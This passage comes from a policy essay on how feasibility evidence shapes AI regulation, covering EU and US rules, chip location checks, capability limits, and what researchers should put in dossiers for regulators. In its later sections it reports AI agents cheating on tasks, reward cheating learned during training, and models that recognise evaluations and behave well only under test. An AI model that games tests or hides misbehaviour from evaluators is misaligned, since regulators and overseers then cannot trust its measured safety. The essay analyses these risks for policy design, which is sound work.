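| RAISE Act | "Due care", in the statement of intent | As in California, plus registration and 72-hour incident reports | No, but the regulator can add rules |
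| White House Accord | Sound internal controls and oversight | Whether a safety team and an auditor are in place by 31 December | Not before the January standards |

### Did missing detail or politics hold the rules back?

The AI Act's duties for "high-risk" systems, such as software for hiring, lending or policing, are the clearest example of missing technical detail delaying a rule. Developers were to meet duties on accuracy, human oversight and record-keeping from August 2026. The Act states these duties in general terms and relies on harmonised standards from Europe's official standards bodies for the detail. The bodies missed their April 2025 deadline. In November 2025 the Commission proposed to postpone the duties until standards or other guidance were ready, with a final date after which they would apply regardless. Legislators instead chose fixed dates of December 2027 for most of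 these uses and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

In this case, the techniques already existed. Companies tested software for accuracy and kept logs, but no one had agreed how accurate a hiring tool had to be or how to measure its accuracy. The obstacle was the third premise, that someone can write good practice down as a duty an outsider can check.

Unfinished standards also gave opponents a respectable reason to ask for a delay they already wanted. In July 2025 the heads of dozens of European companies, including Airbus and ASML, had called for a two-year pause, and the Commission was already trying to cut regulation to help European business. The missing standards still seem to have mattered. The Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect on schedule in August 2025, a few weeks after the code of practice appeared, despite similar pressure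 for a pause. But in a statement published by artificialintelligenceact.eu, the code's chairs expected it to cover only about 5 to 15 companies. The high-risk duties affect thousands, so delaying them had many more supporters.

In the United States, politics explains more about which duties became law. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine frameworks for frontier AI, finds that the most demanding state bills failed while modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers to be able to shut down a model completely. None of the later bills in California, New York, Illinois or Michigan contains that duty.

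Outside audits are a more useful test, because several states considered the same requirement at about the same time. California's legislators added an audit duty to SB 53 in July 2025 and removed it before the final vote. New York's legislators dropped theirs after fierce opposition. Illinois kept it in SB 315, which was approved in 2026. All three states had the same auditors available, so doubts about feasibility cannot easily explain why only one kept the duty. Feasibility may still have been a real concern. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation accepts in its proposal for federal law, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, that no healthy market in independent verification exists yet.

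Federal officials have also opposed state AI rules in general. In 2025, Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws before dropping it. That December, Trump ordered a task force to challenge such laws in court and outlined limits on federal funding for states with "onerous" ones. When the companies signed the accord, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026). Proof that a safeguard is cheap does little to persuade officials who object to regulation itself.

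According to CSIS, a demonstration of danger did shift the administration. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model, which could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities without human help. The White House then considered reviewing the most capable models before release, though its June order made this voluntary. Also in June, it used export controls to block foreign access to Mythos and another Anthropic model. As Kingdon's theory would predict, officials used the solution that was ready, because export controls were already law and no agreed safety standard existed.

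### Checking where chips are

US export controls restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China, but smugglers buy the chips through other countries. In May 2025 Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require exporters to equip advanced chips with a way to verify their location. Reuters reported that month that Nvidia, the largest maker of these chips, had said publicly that it could not track its products after selling them, and that Google already tracked the location of AI chips across its own data centres. Nvidia later built software that does much of the tracking it had said it could not do.

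One way to check a chip's location relies on the speed of light. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back, and the server times the reply. No signal travels faster than about 300 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply after 5 milliseconds means that the chip is at most

300 × 5 ÷ 2 = 750 kilometres away

A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, could not respond to a server in Singapore in less than about 17 milliseconds. Sending the traffic through another country only adds delay, so an owner can make a chip look further away but not nearer. Response times are too coarse a measure to show which side of a border a nearby chip is on, and the method fails if somebody extracts the chip's key and uses it to respond from another machine.

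In December 2025 Reuters reported that Nvidia had built software that can estimate a chip's location, partly from the delay in its communication with Nvidia's servers. Nvidia presented it as an optional service that helps data-centre operators keep track of their equipment. The software undermined the claim that tracking was impractical. It did not show that tracking would catch smugglers, since smugglers can decline to install an optional program or disconnect the chip. Success at locating chips whose operators cooperate was treated as evidence about this harder task, as happened with scanning tools for private messages.

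The bill would give the Commerce Department 180 days to require location checks on chips. It sensibly limits these checks to techniques that are feasible when the law passes, so companies would not have to invent new ones. It would also require exporters to report chips that turn up in the wrong place. Even an imperfect check would be useful, because a regulator could treat a missing reply as a warning and send an inspector.

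Nvidia had also begun raising objections other than feasibility before the software appeared. In August 2025 its chief security officer argued that building kill switches or back doors into chips would create weaknesses for hackers and damage trust in American technology. Chinese officials had just questioned Nvidia about possible back doors, so the company stood to lose customers if buyers believed its chips sent information to the US government. Congress had not passed the Chip Security Act when Nvidia's software became public, and still has not. As with table saws, a working example removed the feasibility objection but left the commercial and political ones.

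### A limit on capability

A regulator could also limit how capable a model may become before its developer proves that it is safe. The Next Web reported that on 30 November 2026 OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested perplexity as the measure.

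Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. For each token in a test passage, the tester notes the probability *p* that the model gave to the token that actually came next:

perplexity = exp(−average of ln *p*)

A model that gives every correct token a 25 percent chance has a perplexity of 4, the same as a random guess among four equally likely options. At 50 percent, its perplexity is 2. Lower perplexity means better predictions, so a limit on capability would set a minimum perplexity, and a developer would need further safeguards to go below it.

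The measure takes few resources to calculate, gives a single number and needs no human graders. Developers already calculate something like it during training. It would also apply before anyone had discovered a new model's dangerous capabilities.

On 4 December Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan published Anthropic's figures on the measure and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push companies towards more reinforcement learning.

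A developer could easily game a perplexity measurement by blending a model's predictions with random guessing. If the guesses get 30 percent of the weight, each correct token's probability falls to about 70 percent of what it was, so a perplexity of 2 rises to 2 ÷ 0.7 ≈ 2.9. The model still ranks the possible next words in the same order and can write the same answers. An inspector with full access could look for this trick, but a developer might train a similar effect into the model, where it would be harder to find.

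The point about reinforcement learning is more serious because it would apply even to honest companies. That stage of training can make a model much better at writing software or carrying out long tasks without making it better at predicting ordinary text, so a company that had reached the perplexity limit could keep improving its models this way. Models also learn to cheat for rewards during reinforcement learning, so the limit could steer developers towards the riskier part of training. California made a comparable mistake when it set no limit for nitrogen oxides.

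Kaplan's objections apply more to the choice of measure than to the idea of a limit. A set of difficult tasks would cover more of what matters, but developers can train on similar tasks, and someone has to keep replacing the ones that models have mastered. Two leading developers have now published ideas about a measurable limit, which gives a regulator something to test. The regulator still lacks evidence of which score, on perplexity or any other measure, corresponds to an unacceptable danger.

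### What a "best available" limit might look like

A limit on misbehaviour could start from what the best models already achieve, as best available technology standards do for pollution. In early December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a test of how often AI agents cheat on tasks across 25 scenarios. The results ranged widely:

| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
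|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

If a regulator turned these five results into a performance standard, a limit at the best score, 0.8 percent, would leave one model on the market. A limit at the average of the best three scores, 4.3 percent, would allow Astra and Fable but not Gemini 4 Neon. A limit of 8 percent would allow all three and exclude only Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash.

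Japan's Top Runner programme averages over everything a company sells, which would treat Google differently. If the limit for that average were 10 percent and Google offered only these two models, Flash could handle less than 4 percent of its usage:

8.0 × 0.963 + 62.8 × 0.037 ≈ 10

Such an average lets a company keep a weak product. It works better for regulating energy use than for regulating cheating, because a customer harmed by a dishonest agent gains nothing from another model's good behaviour.

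The 8 percent limit is the best supported, since three companies have met it with different models, but the scores do not show how they did it or what it cost. Google's two results could mean that Google knows how to reduce cheating and has not applied the method to Flash, or that the method works only on larger and more expensive models. A company could also object, as in the lime kiln case, that the tested models do not represent the industry.

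#### How companies could game it

With only 25 scenarios, each one is worth 4 percentage points. A model that always cheated in one scenario and never in the others would score 4.0 percent, almost the same as Fable's score. Adding or removing a single scenario could therefore decide whether a model meets a limit of 4.3 percent, and companies would fight over which scenarios to include.

A model that cheats too often could also pass by chance. Suppose an inspector runs each scenario ten times, for 250 runs in all, and the runs are independent. A model that really cheats 6 percent of the time would meet the 4.3 percent limit about 11 percent of the time. If its developer could test it six times and submit the best result, it would have an even chance of passing.

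A developer could also train a model on the scenarios once they were public, or submit a more cautious version for testing, as Volkswagen did with its diesel engines. A model that can detect when it is being tested might behave well only during tests. The rule would also need a minimum success rate, because an agent that gives up on every difficult task never cheats. A test can count only the cheating it detects, so a crude limit on cheating could reward models for hiding it, as Google's accidental penalty did.

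Most of these problems have known remedies. The regulator could keep the scenarios secret and replace them regularly, test the version that customers use, fix the number of runs in advance, and publish how often each model completed its task honestly. These measures need a permanent testing body with access to the models. OpenAI would have a commercial reason to support the rule, since a strict limit would burden its rivals more. The companies at the bottom of the table would have the strongest reason to attack the test.

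### Standards that may only rise

A cheating limit based on December 2026 would soon be out of date. ARI proposes a federal system in which a regulator sets minimum standards for developers' safety frameworks, reviews them periodically, and never lets safety margins fall below the level already set. It would cover companies that have trained a model with at least 10²⁶ operations and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year.

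In this plan, proven feasibility "informs the floor but does not cap it", so the regulator can require more than the best company has achieved, as Congress did in 1970. If a developer demonstrates a stronger safeguard, the regulator can also tighten the standard for everyone at the next review. As in Puller's model, that prospect could encourage or discourage innovation, depending on whether the stricter standard would hurt the developer's rivals more than the developer itself.

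ARI avoids one danger of a rising standard by separating technical requirements from the protection they provide. If research produced a cheaper safeguard, the regulator could drop the old requirement as long as the public was no less safe. But this requires comparing safety across years. If testers switch to harder scenarios and the cheating rate rises from 4 to 6 percent, the cause may be worse models or the harder test. Someone would have to run old models on the new test to find out.

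By contrast, the FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, sets no technical standards. King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, explains that the Commerce Department would license independent verification organisations. Every six months, one of these would judge whether a very large developer's safety practices were adequate. King considers the lack of technical standards one of the bill's main strengths, because criteria that suit today's models would soon be wrong.

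Under this bill, researchers with a better safeguard would have to persuade several private verifiers instead of one regulator. A verifier could adopt a new method quickly, without waiting for a review. But each developer chooses its own verifier, and a verifier that demands an expensive new safeguard may lose the client to one that does not. King expects reputation and the threat of losing a licence to keep verifiers rigorous. ARI trusts the market less and would have the government do all the examinations at first. Private verifiers would take over some of them only if enough qualified ones emerged, and the government would decide for each type of risk whether they or its own examiners did the work.

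The FRONTIER Act would let the official in charge raise the computing threshold that defines a frontier model, but not lower it. As developers learn to train equally capable models with less computing, dangerous models could fall outside the law, so King wants Congress to let the official move the threshold in both directions.

A minimum standard that regulators cannot lower would have prevented the kind of reversal that undid the EPA's carbon-capture limits. Congress could still lower it, though, and ARI's whole system would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it.

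## How alignment researchers can produce evidence regulators can use

Some authorities could tighten the rules for frontier models without a new law. New York's financial regulator can issue rules under the RAISE Act, and under the EU's safety code a university's new method could become part of the state of the art that developers must match. But most alignment papers would give these officials too little evidence, because they usually show that a method worked on the researchers' own model, and a rule has to work for every company it covers.

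### What a regulator has to know

In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (2024), Guha, Lawrence and colleagues ask whether companies can comply with a given AI rule and whether compliance would materially reduce the harm at a feasible cost.

A rule can be technically infeasible in three ways. The technology may not exist. Experts may disagree about how to measure the goal, as they do with fairness. Or the available methods may force a trade-off, as when protecting people's privacy makes discrimination harder to detect. A rule that every AI system must explain its predictions would have all three problems, because current methods work poorly on the most advanced systems, experts disagree about the methods, and requiring explanations may reduce accuracy.

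A rule can also be infeasible because the government lacks the capacity to administer it. In 2024, Guha and colleagues thought no US agency was well placed to audit AI systems. Researchers should therefore say who would run their test, with what equipment and at what cost.

Judgements about feasibility go out of date quickly. Guha and colleagues cited watermarking as an example of missing technology because experts disputed whether anyone could do it reliably, particularly for text. Less than two years later, a European code instructed developers to watermark most of the text their models generate, even though users can still remove the marks.

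Most of what a policy-ready dossier should contain answers objections that delayed or defeated earlier rules:

| What to supply | Why the regulator needs it |
|---|---|
| A test method, with the code and data to repeat it | An inspector and a company must get the same result from the same model |
| Results at several model sizes, up to a realistic one | Opponents will ask why a small model predicts a large one, as they did with pilot plants |
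| Full cost, including staff, delay and lost capability | Computing may be a small part of what the company pays |
| The cost to a small developer | A fixed cost that a large company barely notices can ruin a small one |
| Known failures, and what it costs to cause them | The regulator can limit the rule to cases where the method works |
| Replication by a team with no stake in the result | The first team may have made a mistake or chosen favourable conditions |
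| Licensing terms that bind before the rule takes effect | SawStop's patents let opponents describe a safety rule as a monopoly |
| Draft wording for the duty | Writing it down exposes terms that nobody knows how to measure |

Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025), in *Reproducibility*, argue that weak scientific standards in AI research reduce policymakers' ability to act. They recommend that researchers register their plans before running experiments, design studies with more statistical power (the chance of detecting a real effect), and publish negative results.

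Statistical power matters especially for claims that a safeguard doesn't reduce performance. Suppose a filter lowers a model's score on a general knowledge test from 70 to 69 percent. With 1,000 questions, chance often produces a difference of two points between equally good models, so the researchers would probably report no significant loss. They would need about 33,000 questions for each model to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the loss. They would need fewer if both models answered the same questions. A dossier should therefore give the largest loss the experiment could have missed.

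Researchers also have to show that the method addresses a real danger. Guha and colleagues compared ChatGPT's answers about creating a pandemic with Wikipedia and found that both gave similar pointers. Newer models may help much more, but anyone proposing a rule about such knowledge should repeat the comparison with them.

Researchers can use existing policy proposals to decide what to demonstrate next. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that policies relying on controls over computing hardware assume those controls are technically feasible without demonstrating it. Each untested assumption is a possible research project, and some policymaker already needs the result.

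### The cost of a data filter

Suppose it costs $0.5 million to build a filter that removes text about biological weapons from training data, and running the filter adds 1 percent to the cost of training compute. The added cost as a share of the training run is then

1% + ($0.5 million ÷ cost of the run)

| Cost of the training run | Cost of building and running the filter | Share of the run | Share if the filter is free to use |
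|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $0.51 million | 51% | 1% |
| $10 million | $0.6 million | 6% | 1% |
| $50 million | $1 million | 2% | 1% |
| $100 million | $1.5 million | 1.5% | 1% |

If a company accurately reported only the 1.5 percent for its $100 million run, a regulator who applied that figure to every developer would badly underestimate the burden on small ones.

One solution is a size threshold. If legislators think 2 percent is tolerable, they could exempt training runs that cost less than $50 million. But a small model trained on biological data may be more dangerous than a large general one, and models below the threshold become more capable as training gets cheaper. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) argues that thresholds based on computing or model size quickly lose relevance, and that regulators should generally look at what a system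 does and its consequences. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) accept thresholds as imperfect but necessary, and want officials to be able to change both what a threshold measures and where it is set.

The other solution is a freely shared filter. If twenty small developers each built their own, they would spend $10 million in total on nearly the same thing, whereas a government or charity could pay $0.5 million once. Each developer would then pay about 1 percent, plus the staff time to install it. But a mistake in a shared filter would affect every model that relied on it, and someone would have to keep it up to date.

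Delaying a model's release could cost a developer more than running the filter. If the developer expected a $100 million model to earn $1 million a day, a five-day delay for filtering would hold back up to $5 million in revenue. The company might earn some of that later, but a dossier that counted only computing costs would leave out the company's main objection.

### Three ways to write the duty

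The same evidence could support a principle, a performance standard or a design standard.

| Kind of rule | Draft wording | What an inspector could check | What could slip through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principle | "A developer must take reasonable care to keep knowledge useful for biological weapons out of its models." | Whether the company's records show a sensible effort | A weak filter with good paperwork |
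| Performance standard | "A model must score no more than 28 percent on the regulator's secret test of 1,000 questions, before and after a fixed amount of further training." | The score | Knowledge that the test does not cover, or that the model hides |
| Design standard | "A developer must screen all training text with an approved filter and discard whatever it flags." | Whether the training data still contains text that the filter would flag | An ability that survives the filter |

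The 28 percent limit assumes four possible answers to each question, so a model with no relevant knowledge would score about 25 percent. On 1,000 questions, such a model would exceed the limit by chance only about 1 percent of the time. On 100 questions, it would do so about 20 percent of the time, and companies would reasonably complain that the rule penalized them for bad luck. The rule should therefore specify the number of questions.

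The design standard would be easy to inspect. Suppose the filter flags 8 percent of ordinary text and a company skipped it for a tenth of its data. Nearly 1 percent of the training documents would then be ones the filter flags, so an inspector who reran the filter on 1,000 random training documents would almost certainly find some. This works only if the company hands over the data it actually used, so the rule would also have to require a reliable record of the training data.

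A model could pass that inspection and still be unsafe, because even an accurate filter can leave dangerous knowledge in place, as Anthropic found. The performance standard measures the result more directly, but small developers may struggle to meet it on their own. A regulator could combine the two, letting small developers comply by using the approved filter and requiring large developers to pass the test using any method they choose.

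### Where evidence enters rule-making

#### Public consultations

A US agency that proposes a rule generally has to publish a draft, invite comments and consider them before it decides. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,664 substantial comments on 40 federal AI consultations. In comments of equal length, universities cited about 2.4 times as many sources as businesses. About 42 percent of the research papers that commenters cited had not yet passed peer review, so researchers apparently do not have to wait for a journal before submitting their results.

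Tran and colleagues measured what commenters supplied but did not measure whether it changed anything. They cite a survey in which 115 former EPA regulators said they valued comments containing data and technical recommendations. They also cite a less encouraging study of 854 federal rules, in which Love found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came without any change to the binding text. Love argues that agencies discuss comments partly to build a record they can defend in court. A comment that doesn't change the text can still be useful, because an agency that ignores good evidence in its record is easier to challenge.

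#### Standards bodies and safety institutes

A standards body is the natural place for an exact test. The fire-safe cigarette test began in a government laboratory. A private standards body then adopted it, New York used it in its rule, and eventually every state put it into law. In Europe, experts usually join this work through their national standards body and attend meetings for years, which is easier for a large company's staff than for a university team with a two-year grant.

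AI safety institutes can help earlier, because they have staff to repeat experiments and some have access to unreleased models. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) suggests that these institutes should also select the best risk-management practices for developers to follow. Most institutes cannot impose requirements themselves. An institute that helped develop a method, as the UK's did with *Deep Ignorance*, is also a poor choice to replicate it.

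#### The EU AI Office

The AI Office oversees the codes of practice, so it could add a demonstrated safeguard to a revised code. The AI Act lets a panel of independent scientists alert the office to a dangerous model, but has no similar procedure for a scientist who has found a better safeguard. Eder and colleagues want to fill this gap with a public process for submitting evidence.

#### Testimony and expert reports

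Testimony reaches the people who can create a legal duty, but it is better for describing a danger than for explaining a test method. In 2010 a congressional committee held a hearing on synthetic biology after Craig Venter's company announced what Venter called the first life form "out of a computer". Guha and colleagues recall that some people demanded urgent regulation, but the predicted disasters did not follow. In September 2026 the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio told the UN Security Council that AI agents had recently acted dangerously and against instructions, according to Dakota Free Press' *Computer Scientists to Security Council* (2026). A speech like that can prompt officials to regulate, but they need a dossier to draft the rules.

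Governments also commission reports. In September 2024, Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 and asked three experts to advise California on AI. Bommasani and colleagues published a draft in March 2025 and the final report in June, and Newsom signed SB 53 in September. The report didn't endorse any bill, but it recommended more transparency, protection for whistleblowers, incident reporting and outside evaluation. SB 53 includes the first three but does not require outside audits. The report had time to influence the bill because the experts began work a year before the vote.

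### ARIA's Safeguarded AI

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that began as an unusually direct attempt to change policy by demonstrating feasibility. In *Safeguarded AI*, Dalrymple (2024) planned a demonstration to counter each of three doubts: that nobody can specify mathematically what safety means in the real world, that training a system to meet such a specification would be uncompetitive, and that nobody would use the result.

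The planned safeguard was a "gatekeeper". AI systems would first help experts build a mathematical model of a setting such as an electricity grid. The experts would then write a safety requirement, for example that the AI controller must have less than a one in 10,000 chance of harming somebody who would otherwise have been unharmed. Another AI system would search for a proof that the controller met this requirement under every starting condition in the model. A simple program would check the proof, and the operator would switch the controller on only if the proof was valid.

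Ordinary tests sample an AI model's behaviour, whereas a proof covers every case in the mathematical model of the grid. The proof doesn't cover anything the experts left out of the mathematical model, so people would still have to check that model.

Dalrymple hoped to convince scientists around the world that this approach could make advanced AI safe within 15 years and, in the meantime, deliver more than 5 percent of the economic value of unrestricted AI. Under the programme's assumptions, the leading AI powers would then have reason to agree to follow the approach.

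ARIA abandoned that plan because AI progressed so quickly. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that ARIA had stopped choosing a team for the machine-learning work because ordinary frontier models would soon have many of the abilities the team was meant to develop. In the revised plan of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann moved the £18 million for that work to software tools, wrote that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, and redirected the programme towards making society more resilient.

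According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the agency also cancelled the second phase of applications in physical systems, which was meant to produce working deployments. The programme's results so far include a library and mathematical models of pharmaceutical supply chains, which one team built after interviewing more than 80 professionals. ARIA is now spending £22 million on eight projects that test whether AI can help prove that widely used software and hardware are secure. The programme runs until the end of 2027.

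ARIA may still produce valuable tools, but it has not shown the complete gatekeeper working in practice, so no regulator could base a duty on the gatekeeper. Researchers planning a multi-year demonstration should expect the models it was designed for to be obsolete by the end.

### LawZero's Scientist AI

Bengio launched LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, in June 2025 with $40 million from charitable donors (Be Giant, *How to keep AI in check?*). In September 2026, LawZero announced that Canada and Germany would give it up to 300 million Canadian dollars (LawZero, 2026).

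LawZero is trying to build a "Scientist AI" that predicts what is true without pursuing goals of its own. Two features of its training are supposed to achieve this. The system learns to distinguish "someone claimed X" from "X is true", so it can learn from human writing without adopting the writers' aims. Training also never rewards it for the effects of its answers, so it has no incentive to manipulate anyone.

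LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes a mathematical argument that, under stated assumptions, this training is extremely unlikely to produce a dangerous system. The argument does not cover deliberate misuse, isolated honest mistakes, or more capable agents built on the predictor. The researchers proposed experiments to test their assumptions.

The claims about cost are also unproven. According to the announcement, accuracy and safety reinforce each other, and Bengio described the approach to 80,000 Hours, which publishes interviews on global risks, as a change to how developers train a model. Neither source gives a measurement of what that change would cost at frontier scale. According to *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* (Patriquin, 2026), LawZero had about 40 staff in July 2026 and had not settled on a product, although its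 immediate aim was a safety tool that other companies could attach to their models.

A regulator could test a tool of that kind long before anyone replaced today's models. Like the makers of California's exhaust devices, LawZero would stand to gain from a rule that required its product, so an outside team should do the testing.

### Demanding proof can delay a rule

If regulators come to expect a full dossier, companies can oppose any rule that lacks one. Casper and colleagues describe how the tobacco and fossil fuel industries called for more evidence to postpone regulation. They quote a doctor who told Congress in 1965 to take no action on smoking without "reasonably positive evidence", and compare this with recent arguments against AI rules. Their examples concern demands for proof of danger, but companies can also delay rules by demanding proof of feasibility, as a General Motors executive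 did when telling Kenneth Hahn that nobody could order a solution by legislation.

Casper and colleagues distinguish between substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems, and process rules, which govern how they do it. Lack of evidence can justify postponing a substantive rule, but it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because process rules produce evidence. Casper and colleagues list 15 such measures, including registering models, reporting incidents, and letting courts compare a company's safety documents with those of its competitors.

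These measures would also help researchers design remedies. When Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on the causes, so outsiders could not learn from it.

Casper and colleagues are closer to their opponents than their paper's title suggests. They criticise a 2024 article on evidence-based AI policy, but two of its signatories later helped lead and write the California report, which also recommends policies that generate evidence. Guha and colleagues, who warn against heavy regulation, also support reporting of harmful incidents.

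A legislature can prevent endless delay over stricter duties by deciding in advance what happens once the evidence exists. California did this in 1960 by making exhaust controls compulsory once two devices had passed. A modern version could also set a date from which a basic duty applies even if nobody has demonstrated anything.

### Companies and models can game a test

In 2015 the EPA learned that Volkswagen had programmed its diesel cars to recognise emissions tests and run more cleanly during them. In *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2026), Gasser and colleagues warn that AI developers could do the same. They add that a model can learn to perform well on a test without being told to, and that models can now sometimes recognise when they are being evaluated.

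Secret questions do not fully solve this, because a model may recognise the setting even if it has never seen the question. Researchers at LawZero have discussed whether a model could use the kind of random noise added to its calculations to tell that it was in training, regardless of the text it was reading.

Volkswagen's cheating came to light because researchers at West Virginia University measured its cars' emissions on ordinary roads. Inspectors could similarly compare how an AI model behaves in official tests and in ordinary use. Suppose a model cheats in 1 percent of official test runs, and inspectors then find 30 cases of cheating in 1,000 ordinary tasks. If the model cheated at the same rate in both settings, they would expect about 10 cases, and the probability of finding 30 or more would be less than one in a million. However, inspectors would need access to real users' work, which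 raises privacy problems. Gasser and colleagues also cite a 2026 NIST report finding that methods for monitoring AI systems after release are still immature.

They recommend using several competing measures, choosing evaluators with different incentives, and letting every test expire unless somebody confirms that it still works. They would also rely less on fixed targets and more on procedures for deciding what counts as harm, but procedures are harder for an outsider to check. The road measurements exposed Volkswagen because there was a numerical limit to compare them with. A limit with an expiry date keeps that advantage and allows for the test becoming less reliable over time.

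### A partial fix can displace a better rule

A cheap safeguard may persuade legislators that they have dealt with a problem, and it can keep a regulator from requiring a better safeguard even if the regulator weighs costs and benefits correctly. Suppose a partial fix costs 10 and prevents harm worth 45, for a net gain of 35. A full safeguard costs 40 and prevents harm worth 80, for a net gain of 40, so a regulator choosing between them would require the full one. But if companies have already spent the 10 on the partial fix, the full safeguard would prevent only another 35 at a cost of 40, so the regulator would no longer require it.

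Tran and colleagues cite research by Yew and Judge showing that technical claims about AI safety can redirect oversight towards voluntary standards that favour AI companies. Companies may encourage this shift.

A dossier should compare the method with both the best known alternative and doing nothing, and state how much danger would remain. It would still be a mistake to reject a partial fix when the full safeguard is years away. The Montreal Protocol's first limits were partial, and governments tightened them as substitutes improved.

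### Researchers who depend on the companies

Many of the people best able to evaluate a safeguard work for AI developers or receive funding from them. Casper and colleagues cite research finding that a large majority of the computer science professors it examined had received funding from big technology companies or worked for them. They also point out that the 2024 article on evidence-based policy did not disclose the industry ties of five of the 17 people who signed it. A note was later added to the article stating that several of them had other affiliations, without naming the companies.

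A conflict of interest can distort research without anyone lying. Bengio (2026) wrote in an open letter to AI researchers that he had once played down the dangers because he "fell into the trap of motivated reasoning" and believed what let him continue the work he loved.

Regulators need evidence from developers, because only developers can measure a safeguard on their own live traffic. Regulators can require researchers to disclose who paid them, register the experiment in advance and hand over failed runs as well as successful ones. A publicly funded team can then try to repeat the result. This matters most when the result suits the company that paid for it, such as a finding that a strict safeguard is too expensive or that a weak one is enough.
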